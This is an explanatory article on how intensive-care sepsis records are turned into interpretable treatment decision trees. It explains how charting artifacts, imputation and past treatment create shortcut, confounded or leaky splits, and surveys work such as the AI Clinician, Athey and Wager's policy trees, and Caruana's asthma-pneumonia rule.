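# Charting artifacts and past treatment as shortcuts in intensive-care treatment trees

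## How intensive-care records become a treatment tree

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Researchers in intensive care use decision trees called *policy trees* to describe or recommend treatment. Each question, or *split*, is about the patient, and each end point, or *leaf*, gives a treatment. The main appeal of these trees is that doctors can read them. Researchers build them from *offline data*, meaning records of past care, because it would be unsafe to let a partly trained program try out doses on patients.

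Here are two splits that a policy tree for failing circulation might contain:

- Is mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg? If yes, go towards a vasopressor.
- Did anyone measure lactate in this four-hour window? If yes, go towards a vasopressor.

The pressure question makes sense because a vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels, so low pressure is a reason to give one. The lactate question is stranger. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and a high level is a reason to worry, but this split depends only on whether lactate was measured. Patients with normal and very high results go down the same branch, while a patient whose blood wasn't drawn because the nurse was busy goes down the other. Drawing blood does not make anyone need norepinephrine, yet a split like this can predict treatment very well because of how the data are produced.

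### From the bedside to a row of numbers

Most of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Much of the data comes from MIMIC, a database of anonymised hospital records whose third version covers 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. The best-known pipeline comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi, Badawi and colleagues, 2018). Its model, the AI Clinician, suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. It sorts patients into 750 clusters and looks up the best dose for each, rather than using a tree. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) prepared the records of 20,932 sepsis patients in the same way and included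 decision trees among the models they fitted.

An invented patient has a mean arterial pressure of 61 at 00:30 and 58 at 01:30. At 01:45 a doctor thinks her skin colour looks unhealthy and starts norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, along with half a litre of fluid. Her pressure is 72 at 02:30 and 77 at 03:30. At 03:40 a nurse draws blood for a lactate test, and the laboratory reports a high value at 04:30.

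The pipeline first cuts her record into four-hour windows. It averages repeated readings within each window (heart rate, for example) or adds them up (urine output). Her window from midnight to four therefore gets a mean arterial pressure of 67, so the answer to "below 65?" is no, even though the doctor gave the drug at a pressure of 58. The average combines the low pressure that prompted the drug with readings taken after the drug had raised it. The same distortion can affect any patient who responds within the window, and it weakens the split that a clinician would most like to see.

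The four-hour window is a convention that researchers have begun to question. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found the best overall performance and stability with windows of one and two hours, though the ranking shifted with the learning setup. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial outside sepsis, found that fixed windows can produce models that suit only the fixed schedule, and that the usual retrospective tests don't detect this problem when their data uses the same windows.

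Not every variable is measured every four hours, so most rows have missing values, which the AI Clinician's clustering algorithm could not accept. Komorowski and colleagues first carried the last reading forward for a limited time that depended on the variable, which in their view resembles how clinicians think. They then filled the remaining gaps in MIMIC with nearest-neighbour imputation, which borrows values from similar records. If our invented patient has no albumin result, this step gives her an estimated one based on those records.

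After this step the row no longer shows which numbers somebody measured. The tree can split on "lactate measured?" only if the designer adds a column for it, called a *measurement-pattern feature*, before filling the gaps. Even without that column, some of the ward's habits can persist in imputed values that look like physiology.

Treatment records have gaps too. The AI Clinician's second database, eRI, drew on 459 intensive-care units across the United States, and the team worried that some drugs had been given but not entered. They looked for an average of at least six records a day for fluids and for vasopressors, and their data-quality checks removed 331 of the 459 units. MIMIC-III, by comparison, averaged 20.4 fluid records and 31.1 vasopressor records a day. An empty drug field may therefore not mean the same thing at other hospitals as it does in MIMIC-III's Boston records. The drug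 may have been given but not entered, and a tree cannot distinguish that from a drug that was never given.

The recorded onset of sepsis also depends on staff. The pipeline identifies sepsis from an antibiotic prescription and a sample sent for culture, together with signs of organ failure. It sets the onset at the prescription or the sample, whichever came first, so if a doctor is late to suspect infection, the recorded onset is late too. In MIMIC, data collection runs from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it.

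The pipeline encodes the treatment last. It takes the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window and sorts each into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quarters of the non-zero doses. The fluid boundaries are 50, 180 and 530 mL per four hours. The vasopressor boundaries are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, after conversion to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. Combining the two sets of levels gives 25 possible actions. Our patient received half a litre of fluid and norepinephrine at 0.12, which puts her at the fourth fluid level and the third vasopressor level. A tree would learn to predict this pair as the label for her row.

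### What the state contains

The filled row is the patient's *state*, the list of variables that describes her at one decision time. The AI Clinician uses 48 variables. The 2018 paper describes them by group, and the groups include fluids and vasopressors received, and fluid balance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), by an overlapping team, lists 48 variables individually, but none is a drug dose or fluid intake. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) has the same 48 and credits the AI Clinician for them. The table combines the individually listed variables with the extra groups from the 2018 paper.

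| Variables | Kind |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, oxygen saturation; systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure; oxygen and carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | Physiology |
| Lactate, arterial pH, arterial blood gas, bicarbonate, CO2, sodium, potassium, chloride, calcium, ionised calcium, magnesium, glucose, albumin, haemoglobin, white cells, platelets, three clotting tests (PT, PTT, INR), urea nitrogen, creatinine, bilirubin, two liver enzymes | Physiology |
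| Shock index (heart rate over systolic pressure), Glasgow Coma Scale, SIRS (a count of signs of inflammation) | Physiology |
| Fluid output in the window and in total | Physiology, though fluids already given drive it |
| SOFA (organ-failure score), ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen | Mixed |
| Inhaled oxygen fraction, mechanical ventilation | Treatment-derived |
| Fluids received, vasopressors received, fluid balance (2018 paper's description only) | Treatment-derived |
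| Age, gender, weight, earlier illnesses (Elixhauser index), readmission, number of the time window | Background |

The papers do not sort the features this way. Raghu and colleagues call all 48 "physiological features", including the ventilator. But clinicians set the ventilator and, for many patients, the share of oxygen in the air they breathe. Treatment's effect is easiest to overlook in SOFA, a score of how sick a patient is. Its points for circulation rise with the dose of vasopressor, so a split on SOFA is partly a split on treatment.

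Later state lists differ again. The 44 features in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) include total fluid input, cumulated fluid balance and mechanical ventilation. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a newer version of MIMIC and a 41-feature state that includes fluid volume, maximum vasopressor dose and use of hydrocortisone. The treatment-derived features vary between versions of what looks like one pipeline, so a reader has to check the columns, not just the citation of the 2018 paper, to tell whether a tree could split on past doses.

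Which window a dose column covers matters as much as whether the column is included. A dose from the previous window is the *previous action*, which the clinician at the bedside knows, while a dose from the current window is what the tree is supposed to predict.

### How a tree picks a split

At the start, all rows sit together at the top of the tree. The algorithm tries every variable and every cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates the rows by treatment. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

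G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₅²)

where p₁ is the share of rows in the group with action 1, and so on up to action 25. If every row has the same action, G is 0. The more evenly the rows spread over the actions, the higher G climbs. For a question that divides n rows into a "yes" group and a "no" group, the reduction in impurity is

reduction = G(all) − (n_yes / n) × G(yes) − (n_no / n) × G(no)

The algorithm takes the question with the largest reduction, then repeats the search inside each group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum depth.

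An invented example shows how a tree can split on whether lactate was measured before it splits on blood pressure. Suppose there are 100 rows and only two actions, with a vasopressor given in 30 rows and not in the other 70. The impurity G is 1 − 0.09 − 0.49 = 0.42. If pressure is below 65 in 40 rows, and the drug was given in 20 of those and 10 of the other 60, splitting on pressure reduces impurity by about 0.05. If lactate was measured in 40 rows, and the drug was given in 25 of those and 5 of the other 60, splitting on measurement reduces impurity by about 0.14, so this becomes the first split. The formula gives blood pressure no preference over a column that records clinicians' suspicion, and averaging over four hours has already made the pressure column less informative.

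Only a minority of patients receive vasopressors, which gives an advantage to any column that identifies those patients. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort, 35.3% of admissions received one at some point during the 72 hours of data collection. The share is 16.9% in *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), a later benchmark of 35,239 patients, so the choice of cohort alone can change the proportion of treated patients a tree has to separate from the rest.

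The labels can come from three places:

- In *behavior cloning*, the tree learns to predict what clinicians did in each state.
- In learning from outcomes, the tree learns which action leads to the best estimated result, as with the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.
- In *distillation*, somebody first trains a more complex policy and then fits a tree to its recommendations.

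Cloning and distillation can use the Gini rule unchanged, since both label every row with an action. A tree that learns from outcomes needs a different score, usually an estimate of how well patients would fare on each side of the split. Matsson and colleagues used cloning, so their sepsis trees model what doctors do, not what they should do.

### Shortcut, confounding and leakage

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts well in the training records for a reason that doesn't hold where the policy will be used. For example, a tree might split on the last vasopressor dose. Staff often leave a drip running, so in the records the last dose predicts the next one well. But a tree that repeats the last order doesn't help a doctor decide whether to stop the drip.

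*Confounding* is distortion caused by something that influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. For example, sicker patients get more drugs and die more often. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, explains that a naive program may conclude that any drug causes death, because doctors do not prescribe drugs to healthy people. Komorowski and colleagues found a clearer case in patients whose doctors had given up on a cure. When doctors withdraw treatment from these patients, they stop the vasopressor, and death follows. The team removed patients who had received vasopressors, came off them by the end of data collection and died within the next 24 hours, because the program would have learned spurious actions from their records. This rule addresses only this pattern. Raghu and colleagues concede that factors outside their 48 features could still confound the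 result.

*Leakage* is information in the state that would not be available at the moment of decision, or that contains the answer. MIMIC stores a laboratory result under the time when staff took the sample, so our patient's lactate falls in the window that ends at four, although nobody knew the result until half past. Komorowski and colleagues tested the effect of such delays by shifting the slow laboratory tests in eRI four hours later. The estimated value of their policy barely moved, from 84.5 to 85.1 on a scale from −100 to +100. This suggests that the delays matter little to the average value of a policy built on 750 clusters. It is weaker evidence for a tree, where the top split can use one late result and so affect every patient's path. The shift also did not correct for pressures that staff recorded after the drug had started.

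The lactate split can have all three faults. In the invented record, the doctor worried about the patient's skin colour, which no column records. Skin colour reflects how ill she is, so it is related to both her chance of dying and the decision to treat. This makes it a confounder, and "lactate measured" is a proxy for it. The split also involves leakage, because it uses an event that came after the decision. The nurse drew the blood at 03:40, almost two hours after the norepinephrine had started, but both are in the same row. Finally, the split is a shortcut because it works only while staff reserve the test for patients who worry them. In a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on arrival, it would send every new patient towards a vasopressor.

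The harm depends on how the tree is used. The split may belong in a cloned tree that only describes practice on one ward, because testing and treating do go together there. It causes problems when somebody reads the leaf as advice.

People disagree about what to do with such splits. Some argue that measurement and treatment history belong in the tree, because clinicians act on them and a state without them omits part of the reason for each decision. Others see a strange split as a benefit of readable models, since a person can notice it and trace it to a fault in the data. Still others argue that reading a tree is an unreliable check, because people can mistake a bad split for a sensible one, or the reverse.

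## The view that measurement and treatment history belong in the tree

Suppose two patients each have a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg. One is on no drugs, so her circulation is maintaining that pressure on its own. The other is receiving a large dose of norepinephrine, and her pressure might collapse without it. If the state includes the pressure but not the dose, a tree can't separate these patients unless another column indicates the dose.

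This can reverse the advice from a tree that learns from outcomes. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, all have a blood pressure of 70 and half are already on norepinephrine. Their doctors decide whether to give the drug in the next four-hour window.

| Before the decision | Decision | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| On norepinephrine | Continue | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| On norepinephrine | Stop | 10 | 6 (60%) |
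| Not on it | Start | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Not on it | Leave off | 90 | 9 (10%) |

Patients already on the drug do better if they stay on it, and the others do better without it. Deleting the column for the earlier dose pools the two groups. Of the 100 patients who received the drug in the next window, 38 died, compared with 15 of the 100 who did not. The drug now seems to add 23 percentage points to mortality, so the tree recommends against it at this pressure, even for the patients who most need it. The comparison is misleading because most of the patients who received the drug were the sicker ones already on it.

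### What the comparison assumes

Reading the table row by row is only legitimate under an assumption called *no unmeasured confounding*. Williams, Hoffman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Longitudinal Data*, a tutorial on learning treatment rules from records, define a patient's history at time t as

H_t = (L₁, …, L_t, A₁, …, A_{t−1})

where L stands for the measurements and A for the treatments. If Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, the assumption is

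{Y(0), Y(1)} ⟂ A_t | H_t

In words, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is independent of how they would have fared under each option. Doctors can treat sicker patients more often, provided the history captures whatever made them do so. Williams and colleagues also require that the recorded outcome be the one that the treatment actually given would produce (*consistency*), and that patients with any given history have some chance of receiving each treatment (*positivity*).

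The history H_t includes earlier treatments by definition. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) also includes them in its definition of a treatment regime, in which each rule maps past measurements and treatments to the next treatment. But the history stops just before the decision, so it includes the previous action but nothing that happens later in the current window. This argument therefore does not justify leakage.

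In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) make the same demand in clinical terms. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind the AI Clinician, a program learns a sequence of decisions from their eventual results. They want readers of such a study to ask first whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. In their view, neither a doctor nor a program can dose a vasopressor well without knowing about the patient's heart disease and the last 24 hours. Their example is early fluids, which can look harmful because the sickest septic patients may receive them first. Confounding is a harder problem in a sequence of decisions because it can act over the long term as well as the short term.

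This is expert guidance, not a measurement of how much a missing dose distorts a policy. Twenty-four hours is six of the usual four-hour windows, so a state with only the previous action falls well short of the guidance.

In a longer paper by an overlapping team, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ask how much treatment history a program needs to account for a patient's response to a vasopressor. They say the last dose, the cumulative dose or the full record of doses may be needed, depending on the clinical problem. They also tested how much the choice of summary matters, using 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as a complete summary of the history, and learned a policy. When they repeated this from four other random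 starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

The experiment used cluster policies rather than trees. It shows that the advice is very sensitive to how a designer compresses the history. The team did not compare states with and without past doses, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the last dose would make the advice stable.

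Including more history also has a drawback, because fewer patients share each version of it. In the invented table, all the evidence about stopping norepinephrine comes from ten people. The 2018 paper describes a real case of thin data, in which the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program had almost no untreated patients to compare them with and selected the option that doctors had rarely tried. Recording more about those patients would not have provided the missing comparison.

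According to the 2018 paper, no statistic can show that the records contain every confounder, so the claim that the history is complete rests on clinical knowledge. This helps the case for including more variables in the state, since a designer who can't prove that a column is irrelevant has a reason to keep it.

### What a missing test can tell

The argument for measurement-pattern features starts from the reasons clinicians order tests. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, and intensive-care staff order the test when they suspect a heart problem. Ghosheh, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Missingness in Time-series Electronic Health Records for Individualized Representation*, point out that a missing troponin can therefore mean that nobody suspected one. If a designer fills the gap with the population average, that value comes from patients whose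 doctors were worried about their hearts. It is above the healthy range, so it makes a healthy patient look ill. A tree without a "troponin measured?" column may therefore split on troponin values that patients never had.

An early test of how much these gaps reveal came from Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. They took 10,401 stays in a children's intensive-care unit in Los Angeles, with 13 variables in hourly steps, and trained models to predict 128 diagnoses. For their simpler models they turned the gaps into a set of features:

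- whether staff measured the variable at all
- how often they measured it, and the standard deviation of the hourly record of gaps
- how often the variable switched between measured and missing from one hour to the next
- how far into the stay the first and last measurements came

The LSTM, a network that reads the data hour by hour, instead received a plain marker for each missing value. The table gives AUROC averaged over the diagnoses. For these results, the first two models used hand-built features, and missing values were set to zero for the LSTM.

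| Model | Measurements | Measurements and missingness | Missingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.732 |
| Simple neural network | 0.805 | 0.816 | 0.768 |
| LSTM | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.783 |

Adding missingness helped only a little. The models in the last column received no blood pressures or laboratory values, yet still ranked patients nearly as well. For some diagnoses, missingness alone did at least as well as the measurements. In a comparison that used LSTMs with imputed values, missingness scored 0.90 for end-stage kidney disease on dialysis, compared with 0.85 for the measurements, and both scored 0.84 for acute respiratory failure. The measurements were clearly better for seizure disorder, at 0.76 against 0.64. The single-diagnosis figures are rough, since a tenth of the stays would include only about 25 children on dialysis.

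These models predicted diagnoses but made no treatment recommendations. They used data from the whole stay, and physicians assigned the diagnosis codes during or after it. Staff who know that a child is on dialysis order tests accordingly, so the models may partly have recovered what the staff already knew. That fits the claim that testing reflects clinical judgment, but it doesn't show whether a treatment tree should use that judgment.

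The basic finding also holds in adult data. In *The Missing Indicator Method*, Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) added a yes-or-no column for each variable with missing values and found that this improved prediction on clinical tasks from MIMIC-III. They also found that many uninformative columns can cause overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training data. Their remedy is to keep only the columns that a statistical test links to the outcome. However, this won't separate judgment from routine. If the sickest patients go to a ward that measures everything hourly, columns that reflect the ward's routine will pass the test too.

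Leaving these columns out may not remove the signal. The LSTM of Lipton and colleagues did better when they filled gaps with zeros than when they carried the last reading forward. They suspect that it had learned to recognise the zeros as gaps, and they doubt that anyone can completely hide missingness from a powerful enough model. Similarly, if a designer fills every missing lactate with the same median, a tree can pick out the untested patients with two cut-offs placed tightly around that median. A column that openly records whether lactate was measured is at least easier to notice. Lipton and colleagues also observe that doctors reading a chart infer what other doctors thought from the tests they ordered.

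When a lactate test is a proxy for a doctor's unrecorded worry and comes before the vasopressor, adjusting for it could remove some of the confounding bias that no vital sign captures. How much it removes depends on how closely testing follows worry on that ward.

### Adjusting for a variable without splitting on it

The main objection to this view is that these arguments show only that a fair comparison of treatments may need the variables, not that the finished tree has to split on them.

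Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, give an example from outside medicine. They fitted policy trees to data on 19,170 people from GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Four counties had randomised people separately, with different odds of a place. Pooling the counties created confounding, since 81% of white registrants received a place against 76% of the others, and white registrants also earned more without one. Race and gender therefore mattered for estimating the programme's effect, but the law barred allocating places by them. Athey and Wager used both variables in the estimation and withheld them from the tree.

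A plain comparison put the programme's benefit at $208 of income per quarter. Adjusting for the recorded characteristics lowered the estimate to $141, close to the $146 obtained from the counties' true odds.

Williams and colleagues lay out the method for treatment decisions. They call the full history H and the part that the rule may use V. For a single yes-or-no treatment, the steps are:

1. Predict the outcome Y from the full history and the treatment. Call the prediction Q(H, A), where A is 1 with treatment and 0 without.
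2. Estimate how likely each patient was, given her history, to receive the treatment she did receive. Call this g(A, H).
3. Give each patient a score that estimates the effect of treatment:

   D = Q(H, 1) − Q(H, 0) + [(2A − 1) / g(A, H)] × (Y − Q(H, A))

4. Fit a tree to the scores using only the variables in V, and recommend treatment in the leaves where the average score favours it.

The first part of the score is the predicted difference between treating and not treating. The second part corrects that difference using the prediction's error for this patient, with more weight if her treatment was unusual for her history. The estimate can be unbiased if either Q or g is right, which is why statisticians call it *doubly robust*. With several decisions in a row, the analyst starts at the last one and works backwards.

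Step 2 is behavior cloning, and that model should include the previous action even if the final tree leaves it out. So a sepsis tree that splits on the last dose could be suitable for adjustment but unreliable as treatment advice.

In the invented data, let V contain only the pressure. All 200 patients then fall into one leaf. The drug lowers mortality by 20 points in one half and raises it by 10 in the other, for an average reduction of 5 points, and the tree recommends it. Here is what happens under three designs if doctors follow the advice:

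| Use of the earlier dose | Advice at a pressure of 70 | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No vasopressor | 35 |
| Adjustment only | Vasopressor for everyone | 30 |
| Adjustment and splitting | Continue if already on it, otherwise leave off | 25 |

Deleting the dose from the data is therefore a different decision from deleting it from the final tree. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) points out that, among patients who look alike on the visible features, the average outcome of those who received a treatment is not necessarily the average outcome the treatment would cause. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) explains that causal trees, which choose splits by how much the treatment effect differs between branches, also need a correction for the probability of treatment when treatment was not randomised. *Selecting optimal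 subgroups for treatment using many covariates* (2018) considers a more practical reason for separating H from V, which is that a study may have enough variables to control confounding when later decision-makers have only some of them.

A rule restricted to V cannot beat the best rule that uses all of H. The shortfall comes from patients who share V but need different treatments. In the GAIN data it was too small to see. Trees with two levels of questions improved on random assignment by an estimated $98 per quarter, and a policy without the tree restriction by $95, each with a standard error of $26. In the invented intensive-care data, ignoring the dose at the last step leads to five more deaths per 100 patients. The GAIN result is no reason to expect a similarly small shortfall in intensive care, because the current dose changes what the decision is about.

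The adjustment also has limits. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this literature, lists bounded weights among the assumptions behind Athey and Wager's guarantees, which rules out patients who are almost certain to receive one option. Vasopressor drips come close to violating this assumption. If 99 of 100 patients on a drip stay on it in the next window, the one who comes off gets a weight of 100, and her outcome can shift the estimate substantially. A similar problem arises when researchers evaluate a finished policy on old records, since only patients whose doctors happened to follow it contribute much to the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues report in their 2019 guidelines that a cohort of 3,855 sepsis patients had an effective sample size of a few dozen.

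The objection is stronger for measurement patterns. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* deals with records where patients' characteristics influence when they are observed, which can create false links between treatment and outcome. It corrects for this by weighting patients during estimation, and applies the method to a choice between two antidepressants in British records. A designer could likewise use "lactate measured?" for adjustment and keep it out of the tree. If it is in the tree, a doctor who follows the tree can change its advice by ordering a blood test, before the result is back and without any change in the patient. Lipton and colleagues worry about a related effect, in which a model in use changes how staff treat patients and so undermines its own predictions.

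### Continuing and weaning

The best reply to the objection is that the same advice means different things depending on the patient's current dose. A leaf that gives a low vasopressor dose means starting the drug for a patient on none, but a steep cut for a patient on a high dose. Weaning means lowering a drug step by step while watching how the patient copes, and a tree that doesn't use the current dose can't give the size of the next step. The doctor can see the dose and work out the difference, but the tree still puts two different problems in one leaf.

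Treatment rules elsewhere use the current dose without controversy. Williams and colleagues describe a rule for buprenorphine-naloxone, a medicine for opioid addiction, that can't be followed without knowing the patient's last dose. At each two-week visit, patients who report using opioids get an increase of 4/1 mg a day, up to a maximum of 24/6 mg, and the rest stay on their last dose.

The reply works for the current dose and probably for total fluid. Gottesman and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that excess fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage organs, so a litre given yesterday can still matter today. The reply is much weaker for "lactate measured?". A patient who depends on norepinephrine still depends on it after moving to another hospital, but the meaning of a missing test depends on who orders tests there and why.

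One sensible design uses separate trees for starting a vasopressor and for managing patients already on one. Each tree would cover a single clinical question, and "already on the drug?" could not dominate the splits, because every patient in each tree would have the same answer. The second tree would still have access to the size of the last dose, so if it learned by behavior cloning, it could still gain accuracy by repeating the last order.

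## The view that a readable tree exposes faulty data

A tree that gains accuracy by repeating the last order at least does so visibly. In one published tree for arthritis treatment, for example, the previous action dominates, and any reader can see this and ask why. Supporters of readable models argue more generally that hospital records contain patterns that would mislead any algorithm, so people should use models they can read, and find and remove the bad patterns before the model affects a patient. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from models that predict death, not from treatment trees.

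### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset the networks reached an AUROC of 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking), against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program was less accurate than the networks but learned if-then rules that people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

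Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they had probably sent these patients straight to hospital, and perhaps to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive care then brought their death rate below that of other patients.

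Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of ordinary patients and would kill 20% of patients with asthma under the same care. If intensive care prevents three-quarters of the deaths among patients with asthma, their recorded death rate is 5%. A model trained on these records would rank them at lower risk than ordinary patients. Its predictions would support treating them at home, where their risk would go back up to 20%.

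The data had been entered correctly. The 5% is a good forecast for patients who get the usual treatment, but it is wrong for deciding who needs that treatment. Caruana notes that an insurer could reasonably use such a forecast to set prices.

The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma column, but they dropped the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the network would have recommended sending them home too. The team instead used readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

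Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a *generalised additive model*, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Their version also has a few terms for pairs of variables. A person can plot each curve and read off how much a heart rate of, for example, 130 adds to the score. With 14,199 patients and 46 variables, the model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines too many trees for anyone to read. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

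According to Caruana, the 1990s program had produced no rule about chest pain. The people who read its rules caught a serious fault in the data but missed others, because the rules didn't use the variables involved. This supports the decision to drop the neural network, which may well have learned the other patterns too. It also means a sensible-looking set of rules is weak evidence that the data are sound.

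A tree is harder to repair than an additive model. Someone can flatten an additive model's asthma curve without changing the others, but in a tree the algorithm chose the splits below an asthma question separately for each branch, so removing the question means regrowing that part of the tree. Caruana also advises against deleting the asthma column before training, presumably because related columns such as wheezing would carry the same pattern.

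### What the plots showed about missing values

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, used additive models of the same family to look for faults caused by gaps in the records. In the pneumonia data, the risk curve for heart rate was high at both extremes, as they expected. But between 38 and 125 beats a minute it was flat and above average, as if a normal heart rate were dangerous.

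No patient in the data had a recorded heart rate in that range. The field was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because their heart rate was normal, and the dataset stored the missing values as zero. The model had interpolated between the two extremes. If a nurse entered a true heart rate of 80, the patient's score would be 0.26 higher than with the field left blank, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.3. Chen and colleagues say that earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

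Their second example comes from MIMIC-II, an older version of the Boston intensive-care database. The variable is the ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen, which is also in the AI Clinician's state. A low ratio means the lungs are working badly, and the curve showed risk falling as the ratio rose. At about 323, however, the risk suddenly dropped and then went back up.

Clinicians often skip this measurement when a patient's oxygen seems fine, and 60% of patients had no value. Somebody had filled the gaps with the other patients' average, 323.6. The dip therefore came from a large group of fairly healthy patients recorded at that value. A patient whose real ratio is 323 is in more danger than these patients, and the model would underestimate that danger. Editing the curve can't fix this, because both groups have the same value. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing ratios a separate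 code, such as −1.

A program can do some of this checking. Chen and colleagues calculated how sharply each curve bends at each point and looked for unusually sharp spikes at the variable's average. They found such spikes in 4 of the 13 continuous variables in MIMIC-II, including one in heart rate that they had not spotted by eye.

They also trained models to predict which values were missing. Other columns predicted missing sodium almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. The best predictor was whether bilirubin was also missing, and the bilirubin level made no difference. This is because laboratories bundle tests, and the larger panel includes both, while the basic one includes sodium but not bilirubin. Urea, by contrast, was more likely to be missing when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors saw less need for a blood test. A split on whether a value was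 measured could therefore reflect either how tests are bundled or how doctors judged the patient, and plots like these can help distinguish the two.

More advanced imputation makes the fault harder to see. The nearest-neighbour method, which the AI Clinician's pipeline also uses, gives each patient a different estimate, so the curve shifts over a wide range of oxygen ratios instead of showing a single dip. Chen and colleagues think this could do more harm than using the average, since the estimates fall well below the healthy values that they believe most of these patients had. They put healthy values near 1,000, which seems too high. An arterial oxygen pressure of 95 mmHg in someone breathing ordinary air (21% oxygen) gives a ratio of about 450, so some of the estimates may be more reasonable than Chen and colleagues suggest.

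A tree probably wouldn't have shown all this. Chen and colleagues chose additive models partly because the models' curves capture subtle anomalies better than decision trees do. To show the dip at 323, a tree has to split just below it and again just above it, and a shallow tree may not have enough splits to do both.

### Comparing clinicians' expectations with the data

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a procedure and tried it on intensive-care records. They predicted death in hospital from 17 variables in 24,508 MIMIC-II cases. They trained many small trees and converted each path from the top of a tree to a leaf into a rule, such as "age over 75, systolic pressure below 80 and coma score below 10". They then used a second model to select the 126 rules that contributed to the prediction.

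Fifteen clinicians rated every rule without seeing the death rates. They used a five-point scale, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", for how a patient's risk in that group compares with the risk of all patients. This took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules twice and took the difference:

ΔRank = rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' average rating

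The clinicians' ratings mostly followed the death rates. The table covers the twelve rules with the largest disagreements, six in each direction.

| Rules | Clinicians expected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three with low coma scores and lower heart rates | More deaths | Not settled, though the coma scores may be at fault here too |
| Two about patients over about 74 | More deaths | Clinicians overrated the effect of age alone |
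| One with very low coma scores | More deaths | The database gave intubated patients the lowest score |
| Four with high blood urea nitrogen or bilirubin | Fewer deaths | Clinicians underrated these results |
| Two with high oxygen ratios | Fewer deaths | The ratio was a proxy for intubation |

The coma score measures how well a patient responds to other people. Staff couldn't assess this in patients with a breathing tube, and MIMIC-II's maintainers confirmed that the database recorded the lowest possible score for them, which would normally mean a deep coma. When Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed the group in MIMIC-III, 28% of patients with a score below 8 and no tube died, compared with 19% of intubated patients, who outnumbered them by more than five to one. The coma score is also one of the AI Clinician's 48 variables and contributes to SOFA, so a treatment tree could have the same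 fault unless someone corrects it first.

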